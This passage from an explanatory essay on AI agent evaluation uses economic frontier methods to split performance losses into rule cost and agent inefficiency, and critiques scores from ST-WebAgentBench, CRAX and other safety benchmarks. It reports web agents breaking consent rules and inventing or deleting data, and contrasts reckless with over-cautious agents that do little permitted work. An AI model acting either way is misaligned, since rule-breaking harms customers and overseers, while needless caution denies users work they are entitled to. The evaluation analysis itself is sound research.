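O'Donnell and colleagues generalize the method by dividing producers into groups and allowing for "resource, regulatory or other environmental constraints" that may keep a group from using every existing production method. The *group frontier* is the best a group's producers can do under its constraints, and the *metafrontier* is the best they could do without them. For agents, each condition is a group, the group frontier is the restricted best at each level of resources, and the metafrontier is the unrestricted best.

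Suppose a producer in group k makes y units of output from resources x. Let F_k(x) be the most that its group can make from those resources, and F(x) the most that anyone can. Then

$$\frac{y}{F(x)}=\frac{y}{F_k(x)}\times\frac{F_k(x)}{F(x)} .$$

The left-hand side is the producer's efficiency against the metafrontier. The first factor on the right is its efficiency within the group, and the second is the *metatechnology ratio*. The equation holds because F_k(x) cancels. The ratio cannot exceed 1, because anything the group can do under its constraints is also possible without them.

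In an example from O'Donnell and colleagues, a producer makes 60% of the most that any producer could make from the same inputs, and 80% of the most that its own group could. The metatechnology ratio is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, so even a fully efficient producer in that group would make only 75% of the unrestricted maximum. Separating this ratio from efficiency within the group helps governments choose between policies, because training can raise a producer's efficiency within its group, while building a port or relaxing a labour law can raise the ratio.

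They applied the method to agriculture in 97 countries from 1986 to 1990, with four regions as the groups. The output combined 185 commodities, and the inputs were land, machinery, labour, fertiliser and livestock. The two factors can differ widely. South Africa's average efficiency was 0.96 against the African frontier but only 0.61 against the metafrontier, because its metatechnology ratio was 0.63.

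| Region | Efficiency within region (data envelopment) | Metatechnology ratio (data envelopment) | Efficiency within region (stochastic frontier) | Metatechnology ratio (stochastic frontier) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 0.788 | 0.886 | 0.505 | 0.752 |
| The Americas | 0.946 | 0.907 | 0.824 | 0.751 |
| Asia | 0.900 | 0.925 | 0.719 | 0.738 |
| Europe | 0.887 | 0.892 | 0.823 | 0.664 |

Data envelopment analysis ranks Africa as the most restricted region, while the stochastic method ranks it as the least restricted. Some of the differences behind these rankings are tiny, but the United Kingdom's metatechnology ratio falls from 0.94 to 0.56 when the method changes. O'Donnell and colleagues suspect that the data envelopment results are misleading because chance has a large effect on farm output. An evaluator who estimates both frontiers from the results of a few agents could likewise get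 the order of two rules wrong, so it is worth checking whether another method gives the same order.

### The office agent under three rules

The true frontiers for the office are known, so the split is exact.

| Condition | Share of unrestricted best | Efficiency within the rule | Metatechnology ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no rule | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| B: at most 1 risky act an hour | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
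| C: no risky acts | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

For the rival's agent, the equation is 0.48 = 0.96 × 0.5. The agent makes better use of what its rule allows than the company's agent does in condition B, but its rule allows much less.

Neither number predicts how the rival's agent would perform in condition B. The company's agent goes from 0.9 to 0.75 and back to 0.9 as the rule changes, so efficiency within the rule depends on the rule as well as the agent. A ban only requires an agent to avoid certain acts, but using a budget well requires it to count its risky acts and decide which tickets justify them. An agent that handles a ban well may therefore use a budget badly. The only reliable way to find out which agent is better in condition B is to test both there.

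The same comparison is possible in tickets. Write R for the agent's goal value and V for the best attainable in each condition. Then

$$R_A-R_B=\underbrace{(V_A-V_B)}_{\text{rule cost}}+\underbrace{\big[(V_B-R_B)-(V_A-R_A)\big]}_{\text{added regret}} .$$

The formula reproduces the earlier results. It gives 3 = 2 + 1 for the fall from 9 tickets to 6, and 4.5 = 5 − 0.5 for the ban, where the 0.5 is subtracted because the agent's regret falls.

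Both splits assume that the agent follows the rules. If it closed 8.5 tickets in condition B by committing two risky acts an hour, the formula would give 0.5 = 2 − 1.5, and the evaluator would mistake the gains from breaking the rules for an improvement in efficiency.

### Ratios and differences can disagree

The agent's ratio is 0.9 in both A and C, but its regret is 1 ticket in A and 0.5 in C. Whether it works better under the ban depends on the kind of mistakes it makes. An agent that sits idle for six minutes of every hour closes 90% of the possible tickets under any rule, so its ratio stays at 0.9 while its regret falls from 1 to 0.8 to 0.5 as the rule tightens. An agent that mislays one ticket an hour has a regret of 1 under every rule, but its ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.875 to 0.8. Neither agent changes its behaviour, so an evaluator who used regret for the first agent or the ratio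 for the second would wrongly report a change.

The two measures can give opposite results. If the company's agent closed 4.2 tickets under the ban, its efficiency would be 0.84, which is worse than in condition A, but its regret would be 0.8, which is better. The same conflict occurs for any result between 4 and 4.5 tickets. In condition B, both measures are worse than without a rule, since the ratio is lower and the regret is higher. The conclusion that the agent copes badly with the budget rule is therefore safer than any conclusion about how it copes with the ban.

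Ratios also need a meaningful zero. Suppose customers withdraw two tickets an hour on their own, and the ticket system counts them as closed. The agent's efficiency becomes 11/12, or 0.917, in condition A and 6.5/7, or 0.929, in condition C. The ban now seems to improve the agent's work, although the work hasn't changed. Regret is unaffected because the extra tickets cancel out.

Unlike ratios, differences keep their units, so an evaluator can't average a regret of two tickets with a regret of three software bugs. A large office will also have more regret than a small one that works equally well. Economists use both kinds of measure. *Comparing group performance over time through the Luenberger productivity indicator* (Aparicio, Ortiz and Santín, 2021) extends a ratio-based comparison of groups to additive measures and applies it to school ownership in European countries. Tickets are the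 natural unit for a company deciding whether a rule is worth the lost output, but ratios are better for comparing an office agent with a coding agent.

### When the order of changes matters

The ratios in conditions A and B also divide the change between the rule and the agent:

$$\frac{R_B}{R_A}=\frac{V_B}{V_A}\times\frac{R_B/V_B}{R_A/V_A},\qquad 0.667=0.8\times0.833 .$$

The rule accounts for 55% of the fall when measured on a logarithmic scale and two-thirds when measured in tickets. The shares differ because the ratio compares the agent's efficiency across conditions, while the split in tickets compares its regret.

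Converting the ratios back into tickets makes the split between the rule and the agent's lower efficiency depend on which change comes first. If the rule changes first, while the agent still works at 90% efficiency, the rule accounts for a loss of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 tickets, and the fall in efficiency to 75% accounts for another 1.2. If efficiency falls first, each accounts for 1.5. The formula with rule cost and added regret doesn't depend on the order, which is a good reason to use it when the answer has to be in tickets.

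A more serious problem arises when resources change along with the rule. Suppose the best attainable results depend on the computing budget as follows.

| Computing budget | No rule | Condition B | Condition C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 an hour | 10 tickets | 8 tickets | 5 tickets |
| $2 an hour | 5 tickets | 4.5 tickets | 4 tickets |

The company introduces the rule in condition B and at the same time halves the computing budget from four dollars to two. The agent goes from closing 9 tickets an hour to closing 3.6. With a four-dollar budget, the rule lowers the best attainable result to 80% of what it would be without the rule, but with a two-dollar budget, only to 90%. Both figures correctly measure the rule's effect, the first if the rule change is counted before the budget cut and the second if it is counted after.

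The *Malmquist index*, which economists use to track productivity over time, deals with this by taking the geometric mean of the two figures. It has two factors, one for the change in the producer's efficiency and one for the shift in the frontier. Dyson and Camanho adapted it to compare groups, using bank branches in four regions. For the office, with x_A and x_B as the two computing budgets, the index is

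$$M=\frac{R_B/V_B(x_B)}{R_A/V_A(x_A)}\times\sqrt{\frac{V_B(x_A)}{V_A(x_A)}\cdot\frac{V_B(x_B)}{V_A(x_B)}} .$$

The agent's efficiency falls from 9/10 to 3.6/4.5, so the first factor is 0.89. The second is the square root of 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.85, and their product, the index, is 0.75. The number of tickets falls much further, to 40% of its earlier level, because it also reflects the direct effect of the smaller computing budget, which the index leaves out. Calculated with the same kind of average, that effect is a factor of 0.53. Multiplying all three factors gives 0.4.

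Averaging treats both orders equally, but with more than two conditions the comparisons may not be consistent with each other. Suppose the evaluator tests agents at four dollars in A, two dollars in B and four dollars in C. The frontier factor is 0.85 from A to B and 0.75 from B to C, which together imply 0.63 from A to C, but comparing A and C directly gives 0.5. *A new approach for measuring productivity gaps across groups*, by Cordero and Santín, describes two options. An evaluator can use one reference frontier for every comparison, which makes the results consistent but dependent on the reference, or use no single reference and accept inconsistent results.

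Their own solution compares the groups' frontiers at a large number of artificial producers, spread evenly over all combinations of inputs and outputs, rather than at the real ones. They tried it on seventy years of footballers from Barcelona and Real Madrid. The results don't depend on which real group serves as the reference, and comparing group A with B and B with C also gives the comparison of A with C. For agents, though, many of those combinations would be ones nobody would use, such as a vast computing budget with hardly any tickets closed.

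A simpler option is to give every condition the same budget. At four dollars, the office's frontier factors are then 0.8 from A to B and 0.625 from B to C, and their product is exactly 0.5. If the company uses several budgets, the evaluator can repeat the comparison at each one.

### Rules that overlap

Tightening a limit on risky acts only removes policies, so the feasible sets in the office are nested. The feasible sets of two different rules often overlap without either containing the other. This is true of the two rules for billing complaints, one of which forbids unchecked account changes and the other unapproved credits. The best attainable rate was 10 tickets an hour with neither rule, 9 with either one alone and 5 with both.

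Replacing the account rule with the credit rule therefore leaves the best attainable rate at 9, whichever step the company takes first. But the two rules permit different methods, and an agent may be much better at the methods permitted by one rule than at those permitted by the other. Suppose it closes 8 tickets under the account rule and 6 under the credit rule. The entire drop of 2 tickets is added regret, because a perfect agent would close 9 under either rule. If the two rules protect customers equally well, the company might therefore keep the account rule, even though the rule costs are identical.

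The mix of tasks can also determine which of two overlapping rules is stricter. Charnes and Cooper illustrate this with two school programmes whose frontiers cross, so each is better for some combinations of inputs. The office would probably lose more tickets to the account rule in a week when many customers had moved house, and more to the credit rule after a billing error. A rule's metatechnology ratio therefore applies to a particular mix of tasks, and an evaluator who compares two rules on different mixes could easily rank them wrongly.

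### Common frontiers with a dent

Overlapping rules cause no difficulty for the metafrontier if the evaluator has tested agents with no rule. The feasible set without a rule contains all the others, so its frontier is the common frontier. If no such test exists, for example because the rules are legal requirements, the evaluator has to build the common frontier from the results under each rule, and that frontier may bend inward in places.

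Suppose one rule requires a person to approve every risky action, and another requires an automated check that uses a lot of computation. The table shows the highest attainable number of tickets per hour.

| Computing budget | Approval rule | Automated-check rule |
|---|---|---|
| $2 an hour | 5 | 2 |
| $4 an hour | 6 | 6 |
| $6 an hour | 6.5 | 10 |

With four dollars, an agent can close at most 6 tickets under either rule. But data envelopment analysis on the pooled results allows mixtures of agents from both rules. An equal mixture of an agent that spends two dollars under the approval rule and one that spends six dollars under the automated-check rule would spend four dollars and close 7.5 tickets on average. At four dollars, both rules therefore have a metatechnology ratio of 0.8 (6/7.5) when measured against this mixture, but a ratio of 1 when measured against what an agent can do under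 a single rule.

Which is right depends on whether the company can run two teams under different rules and divide the work between them. If it can, the 7.5 tickets are attainable, but not if a regulator requires it to choose one rule for everything. Kerstens, O'Donnell and Van de Woestyne (2015), in *Frontier Metatechnologies and Convexity*, note that the usual argument for such mixtures, that producers can divide their time freely, ignores the time lost in switching.

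O'Donnell and colleagues knew about the problem in 2008. In one of their examples, a firm's metatechnology ratio is about 0.90 against the dented frontier and 0.81 when a mixture fills the dent. The firm's efficiency within its group is 0.74 in both cases, so filling the dent only makes the group look more restricted. They still filled it when they estimated the metafrontier. Rao, O'Donnell and Battese explain why in an earlier version of the work, *Metafrontier Functions for the Study of Inter-regional Productivity Differences* (2003). Combining the groups' feasible sets preserves all the standard assumptions of production theory except convexity, so they added the mixtures to restore it.

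O'Donnell later changed his mind and argued, with Kerstens and Van de Woestyne, that the common frontier should be the union of the group frontiers, without the mixtures. They compared the two versions on 192 monthly observations of Chilean hydroelectric plants, some with dams and some that use a river's natural flow. Average efficiency against the common frontier was 0.79 with the union and 0.78 with the mixtures, a difference that was not statistically significant. The average metatechnology ratio fell from 0.95 to 0.93, a statistically significant difference.

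The river plants show the error most clearly. Against the union, all 132 of their observations had a ratio of exactly 1, which means that their technology did not restrict them. When the frontier included mixtures of river and dam plants, the ratio fell below 1 for 62 of those observations. An evaluator who made the same mistake with agents would report that a rule restricted them when it did not. According to *Metafrontier productivity indices*, a large majority of the literature still assumes that including such mixtures gives a reasonable approximation. It is safer to score the agent against each rule's frontier separately and use the frontier with the highest attainable result.

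### Tasks that a rule makes impossible

Some benchmarks count completed tasks rather than tickets per hour, and a rule can leave some of those tasks with no permitted solution. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, all of them possible without the rule. The rule makes 20 of them impossible, and the agent completes 60 of the other 80 without breaking it. Then

$$\frac{60}{100}=\frac{60}{80}\times\frac{80}{100},\qquad 0.6=0.75\times0.8 .$$

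These are the same ratios as in condition B. The best compliant agent would complete 80 tasks, so the rule accounts for 20 of the 40 missed tasks and the agent's regret is the other 20. Reporting only the 60% success rate counts all 40 against the agent, even though 20 were impossible under the rule. Excluding those 20 gives the right score for the agent, 75%, but hides how many tasks the rule made impossible.

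Scoring each task separately and averaging the results fails if any task is impossible, because the agent's result and the best attainable result are both zero, and zero divided by zero is undefined. The evaluator can avoid this by dividing the total number of completed tasks by the total number of attainable tasks. Kerstens and colleagues had a similar problem with 29 observations, about 15% of their sample. They could not calculate how little input the other kind of plant would need to generate the same electricity, because the frontier for that kind of plant didn't reach that output with any amount of input.

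The order of division and averaging affects the result even when every ratio is defined. In the agricultural study, Africa's average efficiency within the region times its average metatechnology ratio is 0.698, while its average efficiency against the metafrontier is 0.703. Kerstens and colleagues use geometric means, for which the two figures are equal. But geometric means are useless for agents that fail some tasks completely, because a single zero makes the mean zero.

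Records of individual tasks can show more than the totals. Suppose the agent completed 90 of the 100 tasks before the rule and 30 fewer after it. The formula splits that fall into a rule cost of 20 and an added regret of 10. But the rule cost is what a perfect agent would have lost, and this agent was already failing 10 tasks.

| Tasks now impossible that the agent used to complete | Successes lost on impossible tasks | Successes lost on tasks still possible |
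|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 18 of 20 | 18 | 12 |
| 10 of 20 | 10 | 20 |

In the last row, all ten of the agent's earlier failures were on tasks that the rule has since made impossible. The agent used to complete all 80 tasks that are still possible and now completes only 60. Better training might recover up to 20 tasks in every row, but the last row gives the strongest evidence that something about working under the rule interferes with tasks the agent knows how to do. The cause may be harder tasks rather than carelessness, since a rule can forbid a short solution and leave only a much longer one. A count of completed tasks doesn't account for that difference.

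This comparison requires knowing which tasks are impossible under the rule. A task that no tested agent completed within the rule may only be difficult. Suppose no agent completed 30 tasks, but only 20 of those were impossible. Counting all 30 as impossible would raise the efficiency of the company's agent from 0.75 (60 of 80 possible tasks) to 0.86 (60 of 70), and would attribute to the rule ten failures that were due to lack of skill. A better method is to classify the tasks before the test, by finding a permitted solution for each possible task and proving that the others have none. The proof is easiest when the evaluator builds the task so that every solution requires a forbidden act, such as closing an account that the rule does not let the agent touch.

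## Scores that combine success with compliance

Most published agent tests record what an agent achieved and how often it broke the rules, but not how much the rules reduced its performance or how efficiently it worked within them. Many tests combine achievement and violations into one score, and the way they do so can determine which agent ranks first. Suppose the company gives three agents the same 100 tasks under the same rules.

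| Agent | Completed without a violation | Completed with a violation | Not completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 45 | 45 | 10 |
| Careful | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Over-cautious | 30 | 0 | 70 |

This example assumes that the failed attempts did no harm. A plain completion rate ranks the reckless agent first, at 90%, with no penalty for the 45 tasks on which it broke a rule.

### Completion under Policy

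*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that operate websites and gives credit only for tasks completed without breaking any rule. It has 375 tasks in three business applications, GitLab (software development), ShoppingAdmin (running an online shop) and SuiteCRM (customer records). The tasks include 3,057 rule instances of six kinds. An agent must ask for consent before certain steps; stay within permitted areas; avoid inventing data or deleting records; put the organisation's rules above the user's wishes; resist hidden instructions and protect private data; and report errors openly.

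The benchmark calls these rules "policies", so its main metric is *Completion under Policy*, or CuP. For T tasks,

$$\mathrm{CuP}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} C_t\,\mathbf 1[V_t=0],$$

where C_t is 1 if the agent completes task t and 0 otherwise, V_t is its number of violations on that task, and the last term is 1 if there were none and 0 if there were any. The careful agent scores 60%, the reckless one 45% and the over-cautious one 30%. An agent that refuses every task scores zero, so nobody can do well on this metric by doing nothing.

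Long tasks have several success checks, and a partial version of the metric (pCuP) gives credit if the agent passes at least one of them without a violation. This rewards progress, but an agent that passes one check out of ten scores the same as an agent that passes all ten. A third metric, the *Risk Ratio*, divides the number of violations of one kind by the number of rules of that kind.

Levy and colleagues tested three publicly available agents, all running on GPT-4o. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o, so the absolute scores are out of date.

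| Agent | Completed | CuP | Partly completed | pCuP | Compliant share of completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory | 33.8% | 20.0% | 46.9% | 23.0% | 59% |
| WorkArena-Legacy | 26.0% | 15.0% | 37.0% | 18.7% | 58% |
| WebVoyager | 12.8% | 10.3% | 26.9% | 17.5% | 80% |

On average, the agents completed 24.3% of tasks, but only 15.0% without a violation, so about 38% of their completed tasks involved at least one breach. WebVoyager has the best share in the last column, yet it completed the fewest tasks and has the lowest CuP. Levy and colleagues explain that it seldom got far enough for the rules to matter. The last column also fails to distinguish the careful invented agent from the over-cautious one, since both get 100% although the careful one does twice as much work.

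These figures count a task as a success if any of three attempts succeeded. This is a lenient way to measure compliance, because a compliant third attempt does not restore a record the agent deleted in the first. The agents both succeeded and complied in all three attempts on only 2% to 5% of tasks.

CuP also ignores violations on tasks that the agent fails. If the reckless agent had deleted a customer's record in each of its ten failed attempts, its score would still be 45%. The Risk Ratio does include such violations, but it gives every breach the same weight, so deleting a record counts no more than forgetting to ask permission. It also divides by all the rules, even those that never applied, which makes an agent that gives up early look safe. The agents rarely broke rules about permitted areas, and Levy and colleagues suspect this is because those rules apply late in long tasks.

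### A gap that does not measure rule cost

The benchmark showed the agents their rules at every step of every run, so 24.3% is the completion rate of agents that knew the rules and sometimes broke them. Nobody ran the same agents without the rules, so their unrestricted completion rate is unknown, and the fall from 24.3% to 15.0% doesn't measure how much the rules reduced completion.

The gap counts tasks that an agent completed while breaking a rule. It can be much smaller or larger than the number of tasks that the rules prevent a perfect agent from completing. The careful agent has a gap of zero, even if a perfect agent could complete 40 more tasks without the rules. The reckless agent's gap is 45 points, even if every task can be completed without breaking a rule.

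One consent rule requires the agent to ask the user before clicking the button that creates a record. The benchmark's simulated user always agrees, so an agent that asks uses an extra step but can still complete the task. Following such a rule should therefore barely reduce the number of completed tasks. Even so, 70% of the violations were of rules about consent or about inventing or deleting data. Agent Workflow Memory broke consent rules 37 times, while WorkArena-Legacy broke them only four times.

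Levy and colleagues also grouped the tasks by how many rules applied. CuP fell from 18.2% on tasks with one rule to 7.1% on tasks with five or more (also given as more than five in the paper). They conclude that current agents lack robust ways of handling several rules at once.

That may be true, but an all-or-nothing score would fall anyway, because each extra rule is another chance to lose the credit. If agents completed about 24% of tasks in both groups, roughly three-quarters of their completed tasks were compliant when one rule applied. If they had the same one-in-four chance of breaking each of five rules, independently of the others, they would comply on 0.75⁵, or 24%, of completed tasks, and CuP would be 5.8%, slightly below the actual result. The average Risk Ratio per task rose by about 0.11 with each added rule. If the ratio divides by the number of rules on the task, that rise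 would suggest that agents broke each rule more often. But the paper defines the ratio only for kinds of rule, not for individual tasks, so the rise is hard to interpret.

Tasks with more rules may also be harder, which could explain their lower CuP. The SuiteCRM tasks labelled "hard" have an average of 18.6 rule instances each, compared with 7.0 for the "easy" ones. The completion rate hardly changed with the number of rules (a correlation of −0.14, compared with −0.71 for CuP), which is evidence against this explanation. However, a task can be harder to finish without breaking a rule even if it is no harder to finish. For example, a long form gives an agent more opportunities to invent an entry. Separating the effect of difficulty from that of the number of rules would require adding rules to the same tasks.

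### Safe reward

Tests with simulated robots usually measure success by a reward that can take any value. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, study tasks where any unsafe event is unacceptable, and propose two measures. If R_i and C_i are the total reward and cost in episode i of N, then

$$\text{safe reward}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i\,\mathbf 1[C_i=0],\qquad \text{safety probability}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[C_i=0].$$

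Safe reward is the average return across episodes, counting any episode with a violation as zero. If each task is one episode and earns one point on completion, safe reward equals CuP.

In the Point Goal task, a robot has to reach a series of targets without touching hazards. Three of the training methods that Wagner and colleagues compare on this task resemble the three invented agents.

| Method | Average reward | Safe reward | Safety probability |
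|---|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 2.2 | 0.34 |
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.68 |
| CPO | −1.5 | −1.3 | 0.86 |

FOCOPS would rank first on safe reward alone, although it broke the rule in two out of three episodes. Wagner and colleagues therefore compare safe reward only among methods with a safety probability of at least 50%, which makes their own method, SB-TRPO, the winner. But FOCOPS would win at a threshold of 30%, and a Lagrangian method with a safe reward of just 0.09 would win at 70%.

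Setting a violating episode's return to zero also causes a problem when returns can be negative, because a violation can then improve the score. In a swimming task, the PCPO method had an average reward of −8.2 and avoided violations in 13% of episodes. Its safe reward was still +5, because the filter set so many negative returns to zero. An evaluator could prevent this by giving violating episodes the lowest possible return instead of zero.

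Safe reward also assumes that risky acts are banned. In condition B, where the company allows one risky act an hour, the standard procedure closes 8 tickets an hour and complies. But if each hour is an episode, every episode contains a risky act, so the standard procedure's safe reward is zero, while the careful procedure's is 5. Wagner and colleagues saw a similar effect when they retrained several methods with an allowance of 15 units of cost. For one method, RCPO, the share of violation-free episodes in the swimming task fell from 67% to zero. They treat this as a loss of safety, which is right if violations are banned, but not if the rule sets a budget and the agent stays within it.

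The results for CPO raise the question of how much reward an agent should give up while it learns to comply. When CPO's policy breaks the rule and no small change would fix it, CPO enters a recovery phase in which it ignores reward and reduces the constraint cost as fast as possible. Wagner and colleagues give an example in which CPO can never reach the best safe policy. The agent can enter a rewarding state where one of the actions is dangerous. CPO learns to stay out of the state, but the best safe policy is to enter it and avoid the dangerous action.

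To see whether this happens in practice, they measured the angle between each policy change and the direction that would raise reward fastest. An angle below 90° means a small enough step raises reward. SB-TRPO requires only part of the possible cost reduction at each step. On a driving task, its angles were mostly 60° to 70°, while CPO's were around 90° or more. So at least some of CPO's low reward comes from how it learns to comply, and an evaluator should count that part as regret.

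### Safety gained per unit of reward lost

Another approach is to ask how much safety an agent buys with the reward it gives up. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, use the ratio

$$\rho=\frac{(C_0-C)/C_0}{(R_0-R)/R_0},$$

where R₀ and C₀ are the reward and cost of an agent trained without the rule. A ratio of 2 means that cost fell by 2% for each 1% of reward lost. If the reckless agent is the reference, the careful agent removes all the violations and loses a third of the completed tasks, so it scores 3. The over-cautious agent loses two-thirds of them and scores 1.5.

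That order seems sensible, but the ratio doesn't measure how much safety the agent gains overall. Suppose a fourth agent completes 89 tasks, 42 of them with a violation. It has cut violations by 6.7% and completed tasks by 1.1%, so it scores 6, twice as much as the careful agent. A very small change can have an enormous ratio if it loses almost no reward.

At the other extreme, an agent with zero reward and zero cost scores exactly 1. Papadopoulos and Vouros tested their method, SafeQIL, on four simulated robot tasks. It learns from 40 human demonstrations of each task without being told the rule. Its ratios were 0.38, 1.71, 0.64 and 0.54, so an agent with no reward and no cost would have scored higher on three of the four tasks. On two of those, such an agent would have beaten every learning method in the comparison.

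Comparing SafeQIL with the human demonstrators is more informative than the ratio. On Point Goal, the unconstrained agent earned a reward of 27.5 with a cost of 49.2, SafeQIL earned 5.3 with a cost of 34.2, and the human demonstrators earned 11.4 with a cost of zero. If the robot's sensors give it enough information to match the humans, the safety constraint cannot explain why SafeQIL earned less than half their reward.

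On a box-pushing task, the human earned a reward of 7.5 with no cost, while the unconstrained agent earned 1.5 with a cost of 245. Because the human earned more than the unconstrained agent, the denominator is negative and the ratio is −0.25. The human's performance, the best in the table, therefore scores worse than SafeQIL's, which had a reward of −0.6 and a cost of 57.

Papadopoulos and Vouros also calculate a cautious version of the score, which subtracts one standard deviation from each average reward and adds one to each average cost. On a button-pressing task, this reverses the order of two methods, as SafeQIL falls from 0.64 to 0.39 and a rival that imitates the demonstrations falls from 0.68 to 0.34. Allowing for unstable results is a good idea, but with only three training runs per method, the standard deviations are very uncertain.

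### Choosing what to divide by

Rewards on different tasks have different scales, so averaging them requires dividing by something. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, present a fast benchmark with eight simulated robot tasks at three levels of difficulty and a limit of 25 units of cost per episode. To describe a whole training run, they use a pair of measures:

$$\mathrm{RewEff}=\frac{1}{\hat R\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}R(t)\,dt,\qquad \mathrm{CumViol}=\frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}[\,C(t)-d\,]_+\,dt .$$

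Here R(t) and C(t) are the agent's reward and cost after t steps of training, which runs from T₀ to T₁. *Reward efficiency* is the average reward during training divided by R̂, the highest final reward of any constrained method on that task. An agent that learns quickly scores higher than one that reaches the same reward only at the end. *Cumulative violation* is the average overshoot as a fraction of the budget d. It counts only cost above the budget, so cautious periods cannot cancel out dangerous ones. It cannot be used for a ban, where the budget is zero, because it divides by d.

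The pair provides information that final results omit. At the lowest level of difficulty, the P3O method had the highest average efficiency, 0.59, compared with 0.51 and 0.48 for two Lagrangian methods. It also had the largest cumulative violation on seven of the eight tasks. On Humanoid Velocity, where a simulated person must move forward without exceeding a speed limit, P3O's average overshoot was larger than the budget itself, even though its final policy complied.

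When Tomilin and colleagues choose R̂, they leave out the unconstrained agent, which is trained with PPO, a standard method that ignores the safety limit. They argue that dividing by this agent's reward would push the scores of all the constrained methods towards zero on tasks where staying safe means giving up a lot of reward. This can be checked against their final results.

| Task and level | PPO: reward (cost) | Best constrained method that complied: reward (cost) | Ratio of rewards |
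|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid Velocity, level 1 | 5,376 (1,153) | 2,443 (12) | 0.45 |
| Humanoid Height, level 1 | 5,230 (20) | 4,848 (17) | 0.93 |
| Point Push, level 1 | 64.5 (228) | 64.3 (24) | 1.00 |
| Point Goal, level 2 | 30.0 (97) | 73.3 (25) | 2.44 |
| Spider Lift, level 3 | 15.6 (136) | 0.1 (1) | 0.01 |

The fear is exaggerated at level 1, the only level for which the paper reports reward efficiency. The best compliant method kept 45% of PPO's reward on Humanoid Velocity, the task with the lowest ratio, and at least 86% on the other seven tasks. Dividing every method's reward on a task by the same number also cannot change how the methods rank on that task. It changes only how much each task counts in an average.

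The argument holds for Spider Lift at level 3, where a six-legged robot has to move without putting its restricted feet on the ground. No compliant method moved the robot far. But dividing by the best compliant reward would give a score of 1 to a robot that hardly moved, which is worse than a score near zero. An evaluator should therefore also report the unscaled reward.

Dividing by the unconstrained agent's reward mixes the effect of the limit with the agent's own shortcomings. Dividing by the best compliant reward instead gives an estimate of efficiency within the limit. That estimate is sound only if the agent in the denominator complied, which CRAX does not require. On Point Circle at level 1, the constrained method with the highest final reward earned 120.2 at a safety cost of 46, nearly twice the limit. The best compliant method earned 114.5.

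On Humanoid Height, excluding PPO has the opposite effect. The robot must move forward under a low ceiling, and at level 1 PPO stayed within the height limit without being trained to. Its reward of 5,230 is the highest from any compliant policy on the task, but CRAX excludes it. The best reward achievable within the limit is at least 5,230, so PPO-Lagrangian's 2,793 gives it an efficiency of at most 0.53 within the limit. The limit cannot explain the shortfall, because PPO earned more while complying with it. The best denominator is the highest reward from any compliant policy, however it was trained.

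An unconstrained agent's reward is a poor estimate of the best reward possible without the limit. On Point Goal at level 2, FOCOPS earned 73.3 while obeying the limit, and unconstrained PPO earned 30.0. FOCOPS's policy would also be available without the limit, so the best possible reward is at least 73.3, and PPO fell short of it by at least 43.3. Subtracting FOCOPS's reward from PPO's to estimate the reward lost to the limit would give a negative number. Training settings can matter as much as the limit. On Point Push, changing how far the policy can move in each update raised the reward of three constrained methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, above PPO's 64.5 under the original setting.

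All these scores are for a limit of 25. When Tomilin and colleagues retrained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15 and 35, the lower limit reduced reward much more than the higher one increased it. A concave V\* would produce this pattern, although the agent's own reward need not follow that curve.

### One number or two

The three invented agents come out in different orders depending on the score.

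| Score | Reckless | Careful | Over-cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion rate | 90% | 60% | 30% |
| Completion under Policy | 45% | 60% | 30% |
| Compliant share of completed tasks | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Share of all tasks without a violation | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| Safety gained per unit of reward lost | Reference | 3 | 1.5 |
| Completed tasks minus 2 for each with a violation | 0 | 60 | 30 |

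The careful agent ranks first or ties for first on every measure except completion rate. The reckless agent ranks above the over-cautious one on CuP but below it in the last row.

Both of those scores have the form

$$S(w)=\text{completed tasks}-w\times\text{completed tasks with a violation}.$$

The weight w is the number of completed tasks the evaluator would give up to avoid one completed with a violation. It is 0 for the completion rate, 1 for CuP and 2 for the last row. The reckless agent scores 90 − 45w, so it beats the careful agent if w is below ⅔ and the over-cautious one if w is below 1⅓. A company that would rather lose two tasks than have one customer's account changed without a check should choose the over-cautious agent over the reckless one, even though the reckless one has the higher CuP.

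A single score is still useful for several reasons. A company choosing one agent may not be able to decide from a pair of numbers, and developers need a definite measure to improve. Levy and colleagues favour CuP because it penalises both recklessness and excessive caution, whereas an agent can achieve zero violations by doing nothing. Developers would also find it harder to advertise whichever of two numbers looks better if everyone used the same score.

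But a single score doesn't show what is wrong with an agent. An agent that completes 60% of tasks but breaks a rule on half of those would have the same CuP of 30% as the over-cautious agent. Training that made agents less cautious would help the over-cautious one, which needs to attempt more of what the rules allow, but it would make the other more dangerous, because that agent needs to stop breaking rules.

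Reporting task completion and violations as a pair also shows which comparisons depend on the weight given to violations. The careful agent completes more tasks than the over-cautious one and has no more violations, so it is better at any weight. The reckless agent completes more tasks than either but also commits more violations, so its rank depends on how bad those violations are.

Some evaluators exclude agents that exceed a limit, then rank the rest by reward. This suits a firm legal requirement, but it makes the ranking sensitive to tiny differences. On Point Goal at level 1, FOCOPS earned 37.2 at an average cost of 25.1, and PPO-Lagrangian earned 34.3 at 24.9. CRAX counts only PPO-Lagrangian as safe, although a difference of 0.2 in average cost could easily be due to chance. Publishing each agent's reward and average cost lets readers see how close the decision was.

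For tests that count tasks, the safest choice is to publish four counts: tasks completed with and without a violation, and tasks failed with and without one. Anyone can then calculate CuP or weight violations differently. Counting violations on failed tasks matters because an agent can do serious damage on a task it never finishes.

Some of the careful agent's 40 missed tasks may have been impossible under the rules, so even these four counts cannot show how well it works.

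## Expressing the cost in computation, time and money

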